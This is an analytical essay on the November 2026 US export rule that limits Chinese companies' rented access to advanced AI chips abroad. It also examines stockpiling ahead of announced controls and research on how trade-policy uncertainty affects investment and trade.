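The Bureau of Industry and Security attached a condition to exports of hardware rather than requiring a license to rent out computing power. Under its interim final rule of November 19, 2026, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data center is giving, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5.

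BIS evidently did not intend the threshold to leave room for serious training. It equals about 758 H100s. With Nvidia's newer chips, the National Law Review calculates, it takes 334 B200s or 223 B300s, and the latter would fill less than four racks of the latest equipment. If ChinaTalk's figure of 1.2 million H100s is right, China's rented capacity for advanced training is about 1,600 times the threshold.

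The threshold applies to what restricted companies can use, whatever the size of the data center. An operator with 100,000 H100s may rent 500 of them to a Chinese company without a license. If it rents another 500 to a second, unrelated Chinese company, each customer has access to about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but together they have 15.8 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that BIS did not clearly say whether to add the two customers' totals together.

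BIS anticipated several ways around the threshold, as the table shows.

| Arrangement | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|
| Spreading the chips over several sites | BIS counts linked data centers together if a physical or digital network lets them share work as one system |
| Renting through a company from an unrestricted country | The supplier needs a license if it knows that this company trains models for a restricted company, helps to train them or provides models to it |
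| Taking on a restricted customer after the chips arrive | BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, so whoever holds the chips needs a license |
| Withholding information about customers | BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping |
| Building the chips into foreign-made servers | The usual exemption for foreign goods with little American content does not apply |
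| Renting chips inside the United States | The rule does not cover this, because nobody has exported the chips |

Treating a change of use as a transfer lets BIS control chips that left the United States years ago. The current holder must comply even if it bought the chips second-hand and has never dealt with an American company. Suppliers that ship without a license must now warn recipients in writing that a later change of customers could require one.

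The presumption of knowledge means a supplier gains less by not asking who its customer's customers are. The EAR already define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly likely, but a supplier could often say it had no idea who those customers were. It must now get information on how the data center checks its customers, including whether anyone from a restricted country owns or controls them. Holland & Knight reads the mention of control as going beyond ownership. The Affiliates Rule would require the same kind of research, but here the supplier must research companies with which it has no contract. A data center that has promised its customers confidentiality may have to renegotiate with them before it can buy more chips.

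Including companies that only provide models could have odd results. Suppose a European developer rents 1,000 H100s in Norway and sells access to its model to customers worldwide, including one Chinese company. Read literally, the rule could require a license for the chips in Norway, although no Chinese company has used them to train anything. BIS may not intend this, but a cautious supplier will have to ask whether it needs a license.

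### The exception and the license policy

No license is necessary if restricted companies use the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products, posts or videos. BIS considers such systems less of a security threat. A system loses the exception if anyone uses it to generate new content, and suppliers must report each arrangement, including the customer and the amount of computing power. The exception should help Chinese shopping and social media companies with large foreign businesses, but it will be hard to police because the same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night.

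For everything else, BIS will review applications case by case, but it has not published the factors it will weigh, so operators cannot tell whether it plans to approve most applications or hardly any. BIS expects about 100 more applications a year, according to ChinaTalk. Direct sales to restricted companies still mostly face a presumption of denial, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so a Chinese company may find it easier to get approval to rent 10,000 chips than to buy them. This makes some sense because an operator can cut off a tenant, but nobody can recall chips that have been sold.

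The rule leaves out data centers inside the United States, apparently by accident. A Chinese company that loses its chips in Malaysia could try to rent some in Virginia, and ChinaTalk's writers expect BIS to address this. Until it does, the rule gives Chinese companies a reason to move their work to the United States, where the government could at least watch or stop it more easily.

### Five countries that now need licenses

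The new license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of how the buyer plans to use the chips. BIS found that chips sent there had a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

The exemption for US-headquartered companies also covers their foreign subsidiaries, so an American cloud company can keep equipping a data center in Malaysia while a Malaysian, Japanese or German competitor there waits for a license. The exemption does not extend to the rule on restricted customers, so the American company still needs a license if it rents more than the threshold to Chinese companies. Suppliers that rely on the exemption must report to BIS every month. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*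 (2026), the reports cover the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

When BIS reviews applications for the five countries, it will consider how good the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, more license requirements and a worse status in the export control system. By contrast, BIS will presume approval for most shipments to the United Arab Emirates and require no license for sites it has already approved, according to Legal 500.

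### The transition terms

BIS gave new business no transition period. From November 19, a supplier needed a license for its next shipment if it knew of a restricted use above the threshold. The 30-day savings clause for goods already on their way runs until December 19.

Data centers already serving restricted companies must have a license, not just an application, by February 17, 2027, when the 90-day term ends. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, this duty applies to operators providing a "significant volume" of computing power. BIS did not expressly define the phrase, although it presumably means the same threshold. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that BIS confirmed the February date for some operators in guidance on December 1.

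Ninety days is a short time for an operator to find out who owns its customers, ask what those customers do for others, decide how to count linked sites, apply and get a decision. If the operator takes six weeks to apply, BIS has less than seven weeks to decide. The rule has no provision letting a service continue while an application is pending, and Legal 500 points out that BIS has not explained what happens to an operator that applied in time but got no answer. A clause extending permission until BIS decides would have removed this risk with little harm to security, at least for operators that applied early.

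Comments close on January 19, only 29 days before operators need their licenses, so most will have to apply before BIS can respond to complaints about unclear terms. Katten found one contradiction between the regulation's text and its preamble. The text exempts recommender systems indefinitely, but the preamble gives operators serving them 90 days and then requires a license. Courts normally give more weight to a regulation's text than to its preamble, but operators would be taking a risk by relying on that.

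The 90 days also have a cost for the government. Nobody can store computing time, but a company can use it to finish a model and keep the result. Suppose a Chinese company rents 100,000 H100s and runs them at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. In 90 days it can perform:

100,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

That is three times the amount of training computation above which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a closed model's weights. A shorter transition would have prevented some of this work, but it would also have forced operators to cut off customers before anyone had reviewed the facts.

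### Was some of this already illegal?

BIS claims that part of the rental business has been illegal since October 2023. It bases this on the wording of that month's control, which covers advanced chips sent anywhere in the world "for an entity" headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS says these words have always applied not only when such a company receives the chips, but also when it is behind the purchase or is the data center's main remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power. BIS told companies that had violated the requirement to report themselves.

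Many companies had understood the law differently. The National Law Review points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly say that chips were "for" a company that only rented time on them. In older guidance, BIS had said that renting out capacity was not subject to the EAR. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "significant but contestable".

BIS's position has some basis. The older guidance concerned the rental service, while the 2023 control concerns the earlier shipment of the chips. If a supplier sends 10,000 chips to a data center built for a single Chinese tenant, it is natural to say that the chips are for that tenant. The 50% test is harder to defend. A supplier in 2024 could not have inferred from the words "for an entity" that a tenant with 49% of the capacity was acceptable and one with 51% was not.

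An operator with one dominant Chinese customer needs a license by February, but under this reading its application would give BIS evidence that the original shipments were illegal. If it does not apply, it risks losing access to new chips. Katten advises companies to consult a lawyer before reporting themselves. BIS could have encouraged applications by promising not to penalize past arrangements that operators disclosed by the deadline. Companies elsewhere may also conclude that a practice is not safe just because BIS has not objected to it for three years.

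### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS control exports, re-exports and transfers of items. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) observes that BIS now bases license requirements on services that companies provide with those items. Whether the Act allows this probably depends on which part of the rule a company challenges.

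BIS has a strong legal basis for controlling new chip shipments when the supplier knows what the chips are for. This is an ordinary end-use control, much like the older one on supercomputers. Its authority is less certain when a data center takes on a Chinese customer after receiving the chips, because the chips don't move. But the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country, so BIS can argue that the text covers this case too.

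The 90-day requirement for existing services seems to have the weakest legal basis, because an operator that keeps serving the same customer ships nothing and changes nothing. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the license would lift. This may be why BIS threatened operators that miss the deadline with "future export restrictions" rather than saying they would be breaking the law. The threat is still serious, because a data center that cannot buy new chips or replacements soon falls behind.

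Critics can also point out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud computing, which suggests that the agency thought it needed new authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law. An agency may ask Congress for clearer authority without admitting that it has none, so BIS's support for the bill does not prove that it lacked the power. As with the charges on H200 sales, a court may never decide the question, because the companies affected depend on BIS for licenses. By December 5, BIS had announced no amendment to the rule and no license decision under it, and no company had publicly sued.

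### How other governments responded

China objected within two days of the announcement. A Foreign Ministry spokesman called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). But a week later, China extended its suspension of the gallium ban.

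Malaysia has the most to lose of the five countries. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government first asked Washington for clarification and planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once it had the official requirements. The second finance minister then promised that Malaysia would comply.

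Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepted the rule for American companies on December 1 but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). BIS did almost the reverse, since American companies are the ones that need no license to bring in chips. Malaysia has little power to insist on his terms, because the license requirement binds the supplier whether or not the Malaysian government agrees.

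Malaysian officials also lack the information they need to help enforce the rule. The trade minister told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and asked Washington for a list. BIS will soon have much of this information from license applications and monthly reports. BIS has good reason to share it with these officials if it wants to judge countries by how well they cooperate.

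Singapore offered to help American officials check companies there, though it does not enforce other countries' export controls. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. In statistics from 2025, Singapore accounts for 22% of Nvidia's chip revenue, but only 1% of the chips are in use there. Estimates of Nvidia's losses based on its reported sales by country would therefore greatly overstate Singapore's share.

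### What might the rule cost, and whom?

The clearest published estimate for a host country comes from CIMB, a Malaysian bank. In its worst case, the rule disrupts data centers for six months, delays a quarter of the capacity under construction, and lowers Malaysia's 2027 economic growth by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That reduction is small for an economy that grew 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026. But data center and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of the year, so a longer disruption could lower growth considerably more.

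American cloud companies might win business from foreign competitors that have to wait for licenses. But they cannot count on it, because President Trump has also talked about restricting the data centers that American companies run abroad, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The loss to Chinese AI developers could be large but uneven. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on foreign data centers than some others. A person familiar with Moonshot said that losing all foreign computing power could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. In ChinaTalk's view, the rule could gain the United States about six months of lead in AI, but only if the Commerce Department enforces it. ChinaTalk doubts this will happen, because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote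 the rule and President Trump then pressed Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang.

The Chinese developer Zhipu had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but Reuters reported, citing a source, that the rule could delay it into 2027. The rule is unlikely to have caused the initial delay, because it took effect only on November 19 and gave existing services another 90 days. American companies had also been blocking Chinese developers from training on their models' output. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects this to slow some Chinese releases sooner than the loss of rented chips will.

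## Do buyers stockpile when a control is announced in advance?

Announcing a control in advance gives exporters time to comply, but it also lets their customers stock up on chips, memory or machines before the control begins, which can soften its effect. Companies that rent chips cannot stock up in this way because they cannot save computing time for later.

### How much a buyer can save

Suppose a company uses 10,000 chips a month, can obtain 25,000 a month, and learns of a ban four months ahead. It can put aside 15,000 chips a month, or 60,000 by the time the ban starts. It then has enough for another six months. In general:

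months of delay = months of notice × (monthly supply ÷ monthly use − 1)

The size of a stockpile depends as much on supply as on the length of notice. If the company could obtain only 12,000 chips a month, it would save 8,000 in the same four months and use them up in less than a month.

Stockpiling also costs money. At $12,000 each, 60,000 chips tie up $720 million. If new models halve the price of a given amount of computing power every two years, a stored chip loses about 3% of its value a month. The average chip in the example waits five months, so the company loses roughly $100 million. It would probably accept that loss if it otherwise couldn't get any chips. Storage space is a minor problem for chips but a serious one for chipmaking machines, which need a finished factory.

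The example fits parts such as memory better than finished AI chips, which a data center would normally install immediately. A company that buys finished chips early gains computing power during the notice period and keeps it afterward.

### Huawei's last orders

On May 15, 2020, BIS extended its controls on Huawei to chips that foreign factories made for the company with US technology. It gave the factories 120 days to finish outstanding orders. *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September* (Frumusanu, 2020) reports that TSMC accepted no new orders from Huawei after that day. Huawei could therefore use the 120 days only to collect what it had already ordered.

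Huawei had started preparing earlier. TechCentral's *Huawei outhustles Trump by stockpiling 5G chips* (2020), citing unnamed people, reports that TSMC increased production of Huawei's main chip for 5G base stations in late 2019 and shipped more than two million before the cutoff, enough to keep supplying Chinese phone networks through at least 2021. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* also provides physical evidence of late deliveries. It identified a TSMC-made processor packaged in late August 2020, about two weeks before the cutoff, in a Huawei laptop that went on sale in December 2023.

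Stockpiling helped Huawei less with phones. It had shipped about 240 million of them in 2019, so two million chips would have covered only a small fraction of a year's shipments, and customers are less willing to accept an old processor in a phone than in a base station. Fortune (2020) quotes Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, as saying in August 2020 that its phones had "no chip supply".

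Huawei's accounts don't show how much it stockpiled. It valued its inventories at about 167 billion yuan at the end of both 2019 and 2020, but that total covers goods of every kind, so its chip stocks could have grown while other stocks fell. Cash flow from operations fell 61.5% in 2020. According to Cha's *Event on the 31st*, Ken Hu, one of the company's rotating chairmen, said it had spent a lot of cash on stockpiling chips, but in its accounts Huawei attributes the fall to investment, depreciation and lower debts to suppliers. It also raised its provision for loss-making supply contracts from 4.5 billion yuan to 15.4 billion, partly because it might be unable to use goods it had committed to buy; a phone maker without processors, for example, has little use for screens and cameras.

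Huawei's stockpile seems to have delayed the damage. *Huawei’s plan to stockpile chips didn’t pay off* (Barrett, 2021) reports that the company's revenue still grew 3.8% in 2020. Revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, though Huawei had also sold its Honor phone brand.

### Chipmaking machines in 2023

The United States restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023. The Dutch government announced its controls in June but did not apply them fully until January 1, 2024.

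Chinese customs data show a surge in between. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion a year earlier (Tom's Hardware, *China Imports $5 Billion Worth of Chipmaking Tools*). In the third quarter, these imports rose 93% on the year, and imports of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, nearly quadrupled (TechNode, 2023). In November alone, China bought 16 Dutch lithography machines for $763 million, more than eleven times the value a year earlier (Evertiq, *China's lithography imports from the Netherlands rise 1050%*). China's share of sales at ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the lithography market, rose from 8% in the first quarter to 24% in the second and 46% in the third (Taipei Times, 2023).

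These numbers are solid, but they do not all measure stockpiling. According to TechNode, such equipment arrives six months to a year after it is ordered. A machine that arrived in September 2023 was therefore probably ordered by March, before the Dutch government published its rule. Buyers must have been reacting to the American controls, to rumors of allied ones, or to their own plans for new factories. The notice period then gave the machines time to arrive. Zee Business' *Another ASML tool hit by US export curbs* mentions a rush to beat the deadline, but also says ASML was working through a backlog while demand elsewhere was weak.

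The size of the full-year surge depends on the measure. Hsiao, writing for DIGITIMES Asia, reports that imports of equipment for making integrated circuits rose 46% in 2023 to $27.4 billion. TrendForce (2024) cites a broader measure that rose 14% to nearly $40 billion.

Imports stayed high after the deadline, which suggests that the deadline did not cause most of the rise. China imported 32 lithography machines in January and February 2024, and imports were up 256% on a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chipmaking tool purchases skyrocket*. The article also reports a fall of 44.8% from the previous quarter, but if it compares two months with three, the monthly rate fell by only about 17%. Many of these machines were for older kinds of chip that the controls did not cover.

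### Memory in 2024

High-bandwidth memory sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data quickly. BIS announced controls on it on December 2, 2024, with a compliance date of December 31. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks of this memory in those four weeks, out of a total of 11.4 million it had supplied there directly. Their figures imply that each Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip at the time, uses eight stacks. Seven million stacks would be enough for almost 900,000 of these chips, which is more than all the Ascend chips Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship in 2025.

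This is the most striking case of stockpiling during a notice period, but the evidence for it depends on one group of analysts. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* gives the same figure of 7 million and values the memory at more than $1 billion, but does not appear to have counted separately. TrendForce provides some support by relaying a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute whose sources said Huawei believed it had enough memory for a year's production.

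The buying began long before December. Taipei Times (2024) reported in August that Huawei, Baidu and others had been stockpiling Samsung's memory since early that year because they expected controls. One source said China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of the year.

### The H20 orders of 2025

The government's letter about the H20 gave no notice, but customers had expected it. According to KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, the three companies had prepared since 2024 and asked Nvidia to deliver about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025. One source valued the rush orders at more than $12 billion. Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* reports at least $16 billion of orders in the first three months of 2025.

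Actual sales were much smaller than orders. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s between late January and April 9, when the license requirement began, and could not ship another $2.5 billion that quarter (Nvidia 2025). The order figures measure what buyers requested, and some may have requested more than they needed, hoping to get a larger share.

Stockpiling probably accounts for less than half of the $4.6 billion in sales. Analysts cited by Fortune (2025) estimate that Nvidia sold about a million H20s for $12 billion in 2024, or $230 million a week. The rate in early 2025 was about $440 million a week. But Nvidia did not sell the H20 for all of 2024, so the normal weekly rate was probably higher than $230 million. Demand had also jumped because Chinese companies wanted to run the new models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer.

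In at least two of these cases, the supplier had goods that other customers did not want. ASML's other customers were in a downturn, and Patel and colleagues say Samsung had failed to sell its memory to Western makers of AI chips. The H20 had few buyers outside China. In the formula's terms, monthly supply was far above monthly use. Four months' notice would matter much less for a product that is sold out everywhere.

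### A yearly vote on China's tariffs

US imports of ordinary goods provide better evidence than the chip cases, which cannot show what buyers would have done without a deadline. Before 2002, China had normal US tariff status for only a year at a time. The president renewed it each year, and Congress could overturn the renewal, though it never did. If it had, tariffs on Chinese goods would have jumped to the much higher rates that the United States set in the 1930s.

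Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian (2024), in *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty*, used monthly data to study imports around these renewals. The possible tariff increase varied by product. If importers were buying ahead, imports of products with a large possible increase should have risen more before the decision and fallen more after it. Comparing products in this way removes seasonal patterns that they all share, such as a rise before Christmas, but not patterns specific to products with a large possible increase. Imports of the same products from countries whose tariffs were not at risk provide a check on those patterns.

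The study found that imports rose before renewal and fell afterward. The swing from peak to trough was 62% of the possible tariff change, or about 19% for a product whose tariff could have risen by 30 percentage points. Importers responded this way even though they thought the increase unlikely, with an estimated chance of non-renewal of about 3.2% a year.

Such a small chance can lead importers to stockpile because buying a little early is cheap. A 3.2% chance of a 30-point tariff adds an expected cost of about 1% of the price. An importer that can bring an order forward by a month for less than 1% in interest and storage should do so. Once the renewal is safe, it runs down the extra stock, and the next spring it faces the same choice. A yearly deadline can therefore cause stockpiling every year even if the tariff never changes.

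The condition for buying early is:

p × L > h × m

Here p is the chance that the restriction takes effect, L is the buyer's loss if it does, as a share of the price, h is the cost of holding the goods for a month, and m is how many months early the buyer acts. L can be much larger for an export control than for a tariff, because the buyer may be unable to get the goods at any price. If going without a $100 part would cost a factory $200, L is 200%, and a 3.2% chance of a ban means an expected loss of 6.4% of the price. Buying two months early would then be worthwhile even if holding the part cost 3% of its price a month, or 6% in total. A suspension that governments keep renewing, such as that of the Affiliates Rule, should therefore lead customers who can get extra supply to buy early.

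Imports before the 2025 tariffs followed a similar pattern on a larger scale. According to official US trade figures, imports of goods and services fell from about $419 billion in March 2025, the month before President Trump announced his broadest tariffs, to $351 billion in April. Gold and medicines accounted for part of the surge before the announcement. In May the United States lowered its tariffs on Chinese goods for 90 days, which gave importers another deadline. The Port of Los Angeles handled about 717,000 container units that month and just over a million in July, then its busiest month ever. A pause can therefore cause a rush of imports too. These totals are weaker evidence than the 1990s study because they do not compare products facing different tariffs.

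### Giving less time, or fewer goods

Making a control effective immediately is the simplest way to prevent a rush. Nvidia had just failed to ship $2.5 billion of H20s because of the H20 requirement, and it expected to lose about $8 billion more in sales the following quarter. If BIS had given 120 days' notice, Chinese companies could have received roughly $10.5 billion more of H20s, or about 875,000 chips at the 2024 price.

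Unannounced controls work less well once buyers expect them, because buyers then have reason to hold extra stock all the time. CXMT, China's main maker of computer memory, bought several years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to be added to the Entity List, according to Patel and colleagues. BIS had still not listed it when they wrote in September 2025.

**Secrecy** has the same weakness, and governments are not good at keeping secrets. The press reported the memory controls four months before BIS published them. BIS has to notify two congressional committees and usually consults other departments and allies, any of which can leak. An "is informed" letter involves fewer people but covers only one company.

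A short **savings clause** causes little stockpiling because it covers only goods already on their way. If the company in the first example normally receives 10,000 chips a month and they spend a month in transit, about 10,000 can still arrive, and the company cannot add to them after the announcement. If it sees the rule coming, though, it can place large orders beforehand. This is also the main weakness of letting factories finish existing orders, as BIS did for Huawei in 2020.

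A government could also **limit quantities during the notice period**. If BIS let each customer receive only its average monthly amount from the previous year, the company in the example would get 10,000 chips a month and stockpile none. BIS would have to calculate the average from a period before buyers expected the control, and watch for customers buying through affiliates. BIS planned a similar measure in January 2025, when it intended to count early shipments against the Diffusion Rule's national caps.

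Governments have also **shortened notice periods** after announcing them. In October 2023 BIS gave the industry 30 days' notice of new chip thresholds, but six days after the announcement it told Nvidia that they applied to its data center chips immediately. The Dutch government partly revoked a license for ASML's 2023 shipments of two types of machine, which affected a few Chinese customers, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). Cutting notice short stops an excessive rush to stockpile, but exporters will trust the next compliance date less.

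### What notice is for

Exporters need time to work out which sales a rule covers. Without that time, some stop lawful sales too, as may have happened under the Affiliates Rule. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge is the best-documented cost of a control imposed without notice, although any effective ban on a chip made for China would have caused part of that loss.

Advance notice also lets a government correct mistakes before they do harm. If BIS had taken comments before it listed Huawei in 2019, for example, commenters could have raised some of the questions that BIS later had to answer by rewriting its temporary license. But comments help only if officials leave time to use them, which BIS did not do with the Diffusion Rule.

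Coordinating with allies is the hardest part of preventing stockpiling. Patel and colleagues report that Japanese and Dutch controls often come six months after American ones, or never come. In the meantime, Chinese companies order years' worth of equipment from Japanese suppliers while American suppliers cannot sell. An immediate American rule then does little to prevent stockpiling and shifts sales to foreign competitors. It would be better for all the controls to start on the same day, even if the talks take months and some of the plan leaks. The leak would cause some stockpiling, but so does the delay between countries' rules.

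BIS could limit shipments as soon as it announces a rule but give companies longer to research their customers and apply for licenses. If it had let H20 sales continue for 120 days at the 2024 average, Nvidia could have sold about $4 billion more instead of $10.5 billion. That would have used up some of the stock Nvidia wrote off, but it would also have put about 330,000 more chips in China.

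## What does uncertainty about trade rules do to investment and trade?

A company can respond to a threatened control by buying chips early, but it has to decide whether to build data centers or factories before it knows which rules will apply. Economists have studied such decisions for decades, mostly in connection with tariffs.

### Why a possible rule can stop a project

Much of what a company spends on a data center is a sunk cost, which it cannot recover if the project fails. If it waits, it can still build later. Ben Bernanke showed in 1983 that waiting for news can therefore be worthwhile even when a project looks profitable. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the idea in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

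Suppose a data center costs $100 million. It is worth $150 million if a suspended control on its chips stays off, and $30 million if the control returns, which has probability p. A company that builds now also earns $15 million this year. If it waits a year, it will know whether the control has returned and will build only if it has not. A dollar next year is worth 95 cents today. In millions of dollars, the expected profits are:

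build now: 15 + 150 × (1 − p) + 30 × p − 100 = 65 − 120p

wait: 0.95 × (150 − 100) × (1 − p) = 47.5 × (1 − p)

Building now would make money on average for any p up to 54%, but it is better than waiting only if p is below about 24%. Between those two figures, the company postpones a project that it expects to be profitable. If p is 30%, for example, building now is worth $29 million and waiting is worth $33 million.

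The gain from waiting is the chance to avoid a $70 million loss. The threshold therefore depends mostly on how bad the bad outcome is, which Bernanke called the "bad news principle". If the data center were worth $300 million without the control instead of $150 million, the threshold would rise only from 24% to 31%. Changing the bad outcome matters much more:

| Value if the control returns | Loss | Waiting is better if p is above |
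|---|---|---|
| $90 million | $10 million | Never |
| $65 million | $35 million | 47% |
| $30 million | $70 million | 24% |
| Nothing | $100 million | 17% |

The threshold also depends on what the company gives up by waiting. If it could earn $40 million in the first year instead of $15 million, it should build now at any p below 59%. A boom can therefore keep companies building under rules that would otherwise make them wait.

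A nearby deadline has the opposite effect. If the company will learn the answer in two months, it gives up only about $2.5 million of earnings by waiting, so it should build now only if p is below about 4%. The delay does little harm if the government then makes a final decision. But if the government extends the suspension for another two months, the company faces the same choice again, and a series of short extensions could delay a project much longer than one deadline would.

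### How researchers measure uncertainty

Nobody can observe p directly, so researchers use substitutes for it.

| Measure | How researchers build it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper index | Count the articles that mention both trade policy and uncertainty | The choice of search words decides what counts |
| Company calls | Search for similar words in executives' quarterly calls with investors | Executives may blame trade policy for other problems |
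| Tariff volatility | Estimate from past tariff changes how widely rates could swing | It misses threats that governments do not carry out |
| Tariff gap | Subtract the current tariff from the one that would replace it | It shows the size of a threat but not its likelihood |

Caldara, Iacoviello and colleagues (2019), in *The economic effects of trade policy uncertainty*, used the first three measures. Their newspaper index covers seven newspapers since 1960, and a value of 100 means that 1% of articles discuss trade policy uncertainty. In 2017 and 2018, newspapers and companies discussed trade risks far more than before, but the paper found that tariff volatility hardly rose because actual tariffs had changed only modestly. A suspended rule would likewise not show up in the volatility measure.

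Their newspaper index could miss it too, because the search terms include tariffs, import duties, dumping and trade policy, but not export controls or licenses. An article about the Affiliates Rule would count only if it used one of the listed terms.

*Economic Policy Uncertainty Index*, by Baker, Bloom and Davis, provides a widely used alternative based on more than 2,000 US newspapers. Its trade policy series rose from 195 in October 2024 to 1,402 in November, when Donald Trump won the presidential election, and reached 2,584 in February 2025. In May 2026 it was 1,632. That month, according to Area Development's *Companies Can Plan for Tariffs. They Can't Plan for Uncertainty*, a court ruled a 10% global tariff unlawful, but only for one state and two importers, and an appeals court put the ruling on hold. In September 2026 the series was at 1,401, still about seven times its level before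 the election.

The Busan truce may have eased uncertainty about trade policy in China. Baker, Bloom and Davis's *Trade Policy Uncertainty Index* for China, a separate measure based on mainland newspapers, fell from 757 in November 2025 to 324 in February 2026. But the state controls those newspapers, so the index may partly reflect what editors were allowed to print.

### What happened when China's low tariffs became permanent

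The United States ended the yearly votes on China's tariff status when China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001. The tariffs barely changed, but the threat of much higher ones disappeared, which makes this the closest historical parallel to repealing a control that the government has been suspending for a year at a time.

Handley and Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, compared 3,211 products that China sold to the United States in both 2000 and 2005. In 2000 the average US tariff on Chinese goods was 4%, and it would have jumped to 31% if China had lost its status. The jump varied by product, and from it they calculated how much an exporter stood to lose:

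share of profit lost = 1 − ((1 + current tariff) ÷ (1 + threatened tariff))³

If the tariff jumped from 4% to 31%, the exporter would lose half its profit. By 2005, exports of the most exposed two thirds of products had typically grown to about 3.9 times their 2000 level, compared with 3.2 times for the rest.

Other things changed when China joined the WTO, so Handley and Limão checked whether the exposed products had simply become more successful. Chinese exports of these products to the European Union and Japan did not grow unusually fast, and neither did American imports of them from Taiwan, which joined the WTO a month later but had never faced a yearly vote. The effect also appeared only in industries where exporting has high sunk costs, as the theory of waiting predicts.

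Their model attributes more than a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States in those five years to the end of the threat. About 71% of that effect came from the removal of risk itself and the rest from lower expected tariffs. The model implies that exporters had put the chance of losing the low tariffs at about 13% a year. Alessandria and colleagues, who studied stockpiling before the votes, estimated 3.2%. Over ten years, these rates compound to 75% and 28%. Either could deter a company from building a factory, but the gap between the estimates shows how little anyone knows about what exporters believed.

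The most serious criticism is that exporters may still have been responding after 2001 to the tariff cut of 1980, when China first got the low rates. The products with the largest threatened increase had also received the largest cut, so if exporters take decades to respond, exports of those products would have kept growing faster even without any change in the threat. VoxChina's *Trade-Policy Dynamics* cites research in which trade took ten years to double after countries formed a free trade area.

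*Trade Policy Dynamics* (Alessandria, Khan and colleagues, 2025) uses trade data from 1950 to 2008 to separate the effects of slow adjustment from those of changing expectations. It estimates that the likelihood of China losing its trade status fell significantly between 1986 and 1992 and changed little afterward, even when China joined the WTO. An earlier version, *Trade-Policy Dynamics* (2021), describes the 1980 reform as a surprise that firms at first thought likely to be reversed.

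Handley and Limão have some evidence against this explanation. They found no link between a product's exposure and its export growth from 1996 to 1999, when slow adjustment should also have had an effect. Exports of the exposed products began to grow significantly faster only in 2002. The threat very likely reduced trade at some point, but "more than a third" is probably best read as an upper estimate.

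The disagreement matters for suspended controls. If Handley and Limão are right, firms hold back for as long as a permission needs renewing, and only making it permanent solves the problem. If their critics are right that firms gradually learned to trust a permission the government kept renewing, a suspension with a long record of renewals might do nearly as much for investment as repeal.

Pierce and Schott (2016), in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, studied the effect of the same change on American manufacturing jobs, which fell 18% between March 2001 and March 2007. They measured each industry's exposure by its tariff gap, which averaged 33 percentage points, and compared employment before and after the change. An industry at the 75th percentile of exposure lost about 8% more of its jobs than one at the 25th percentile. They found no such pattern in the European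 Union, which had given China permanent low tariffs in 1980.

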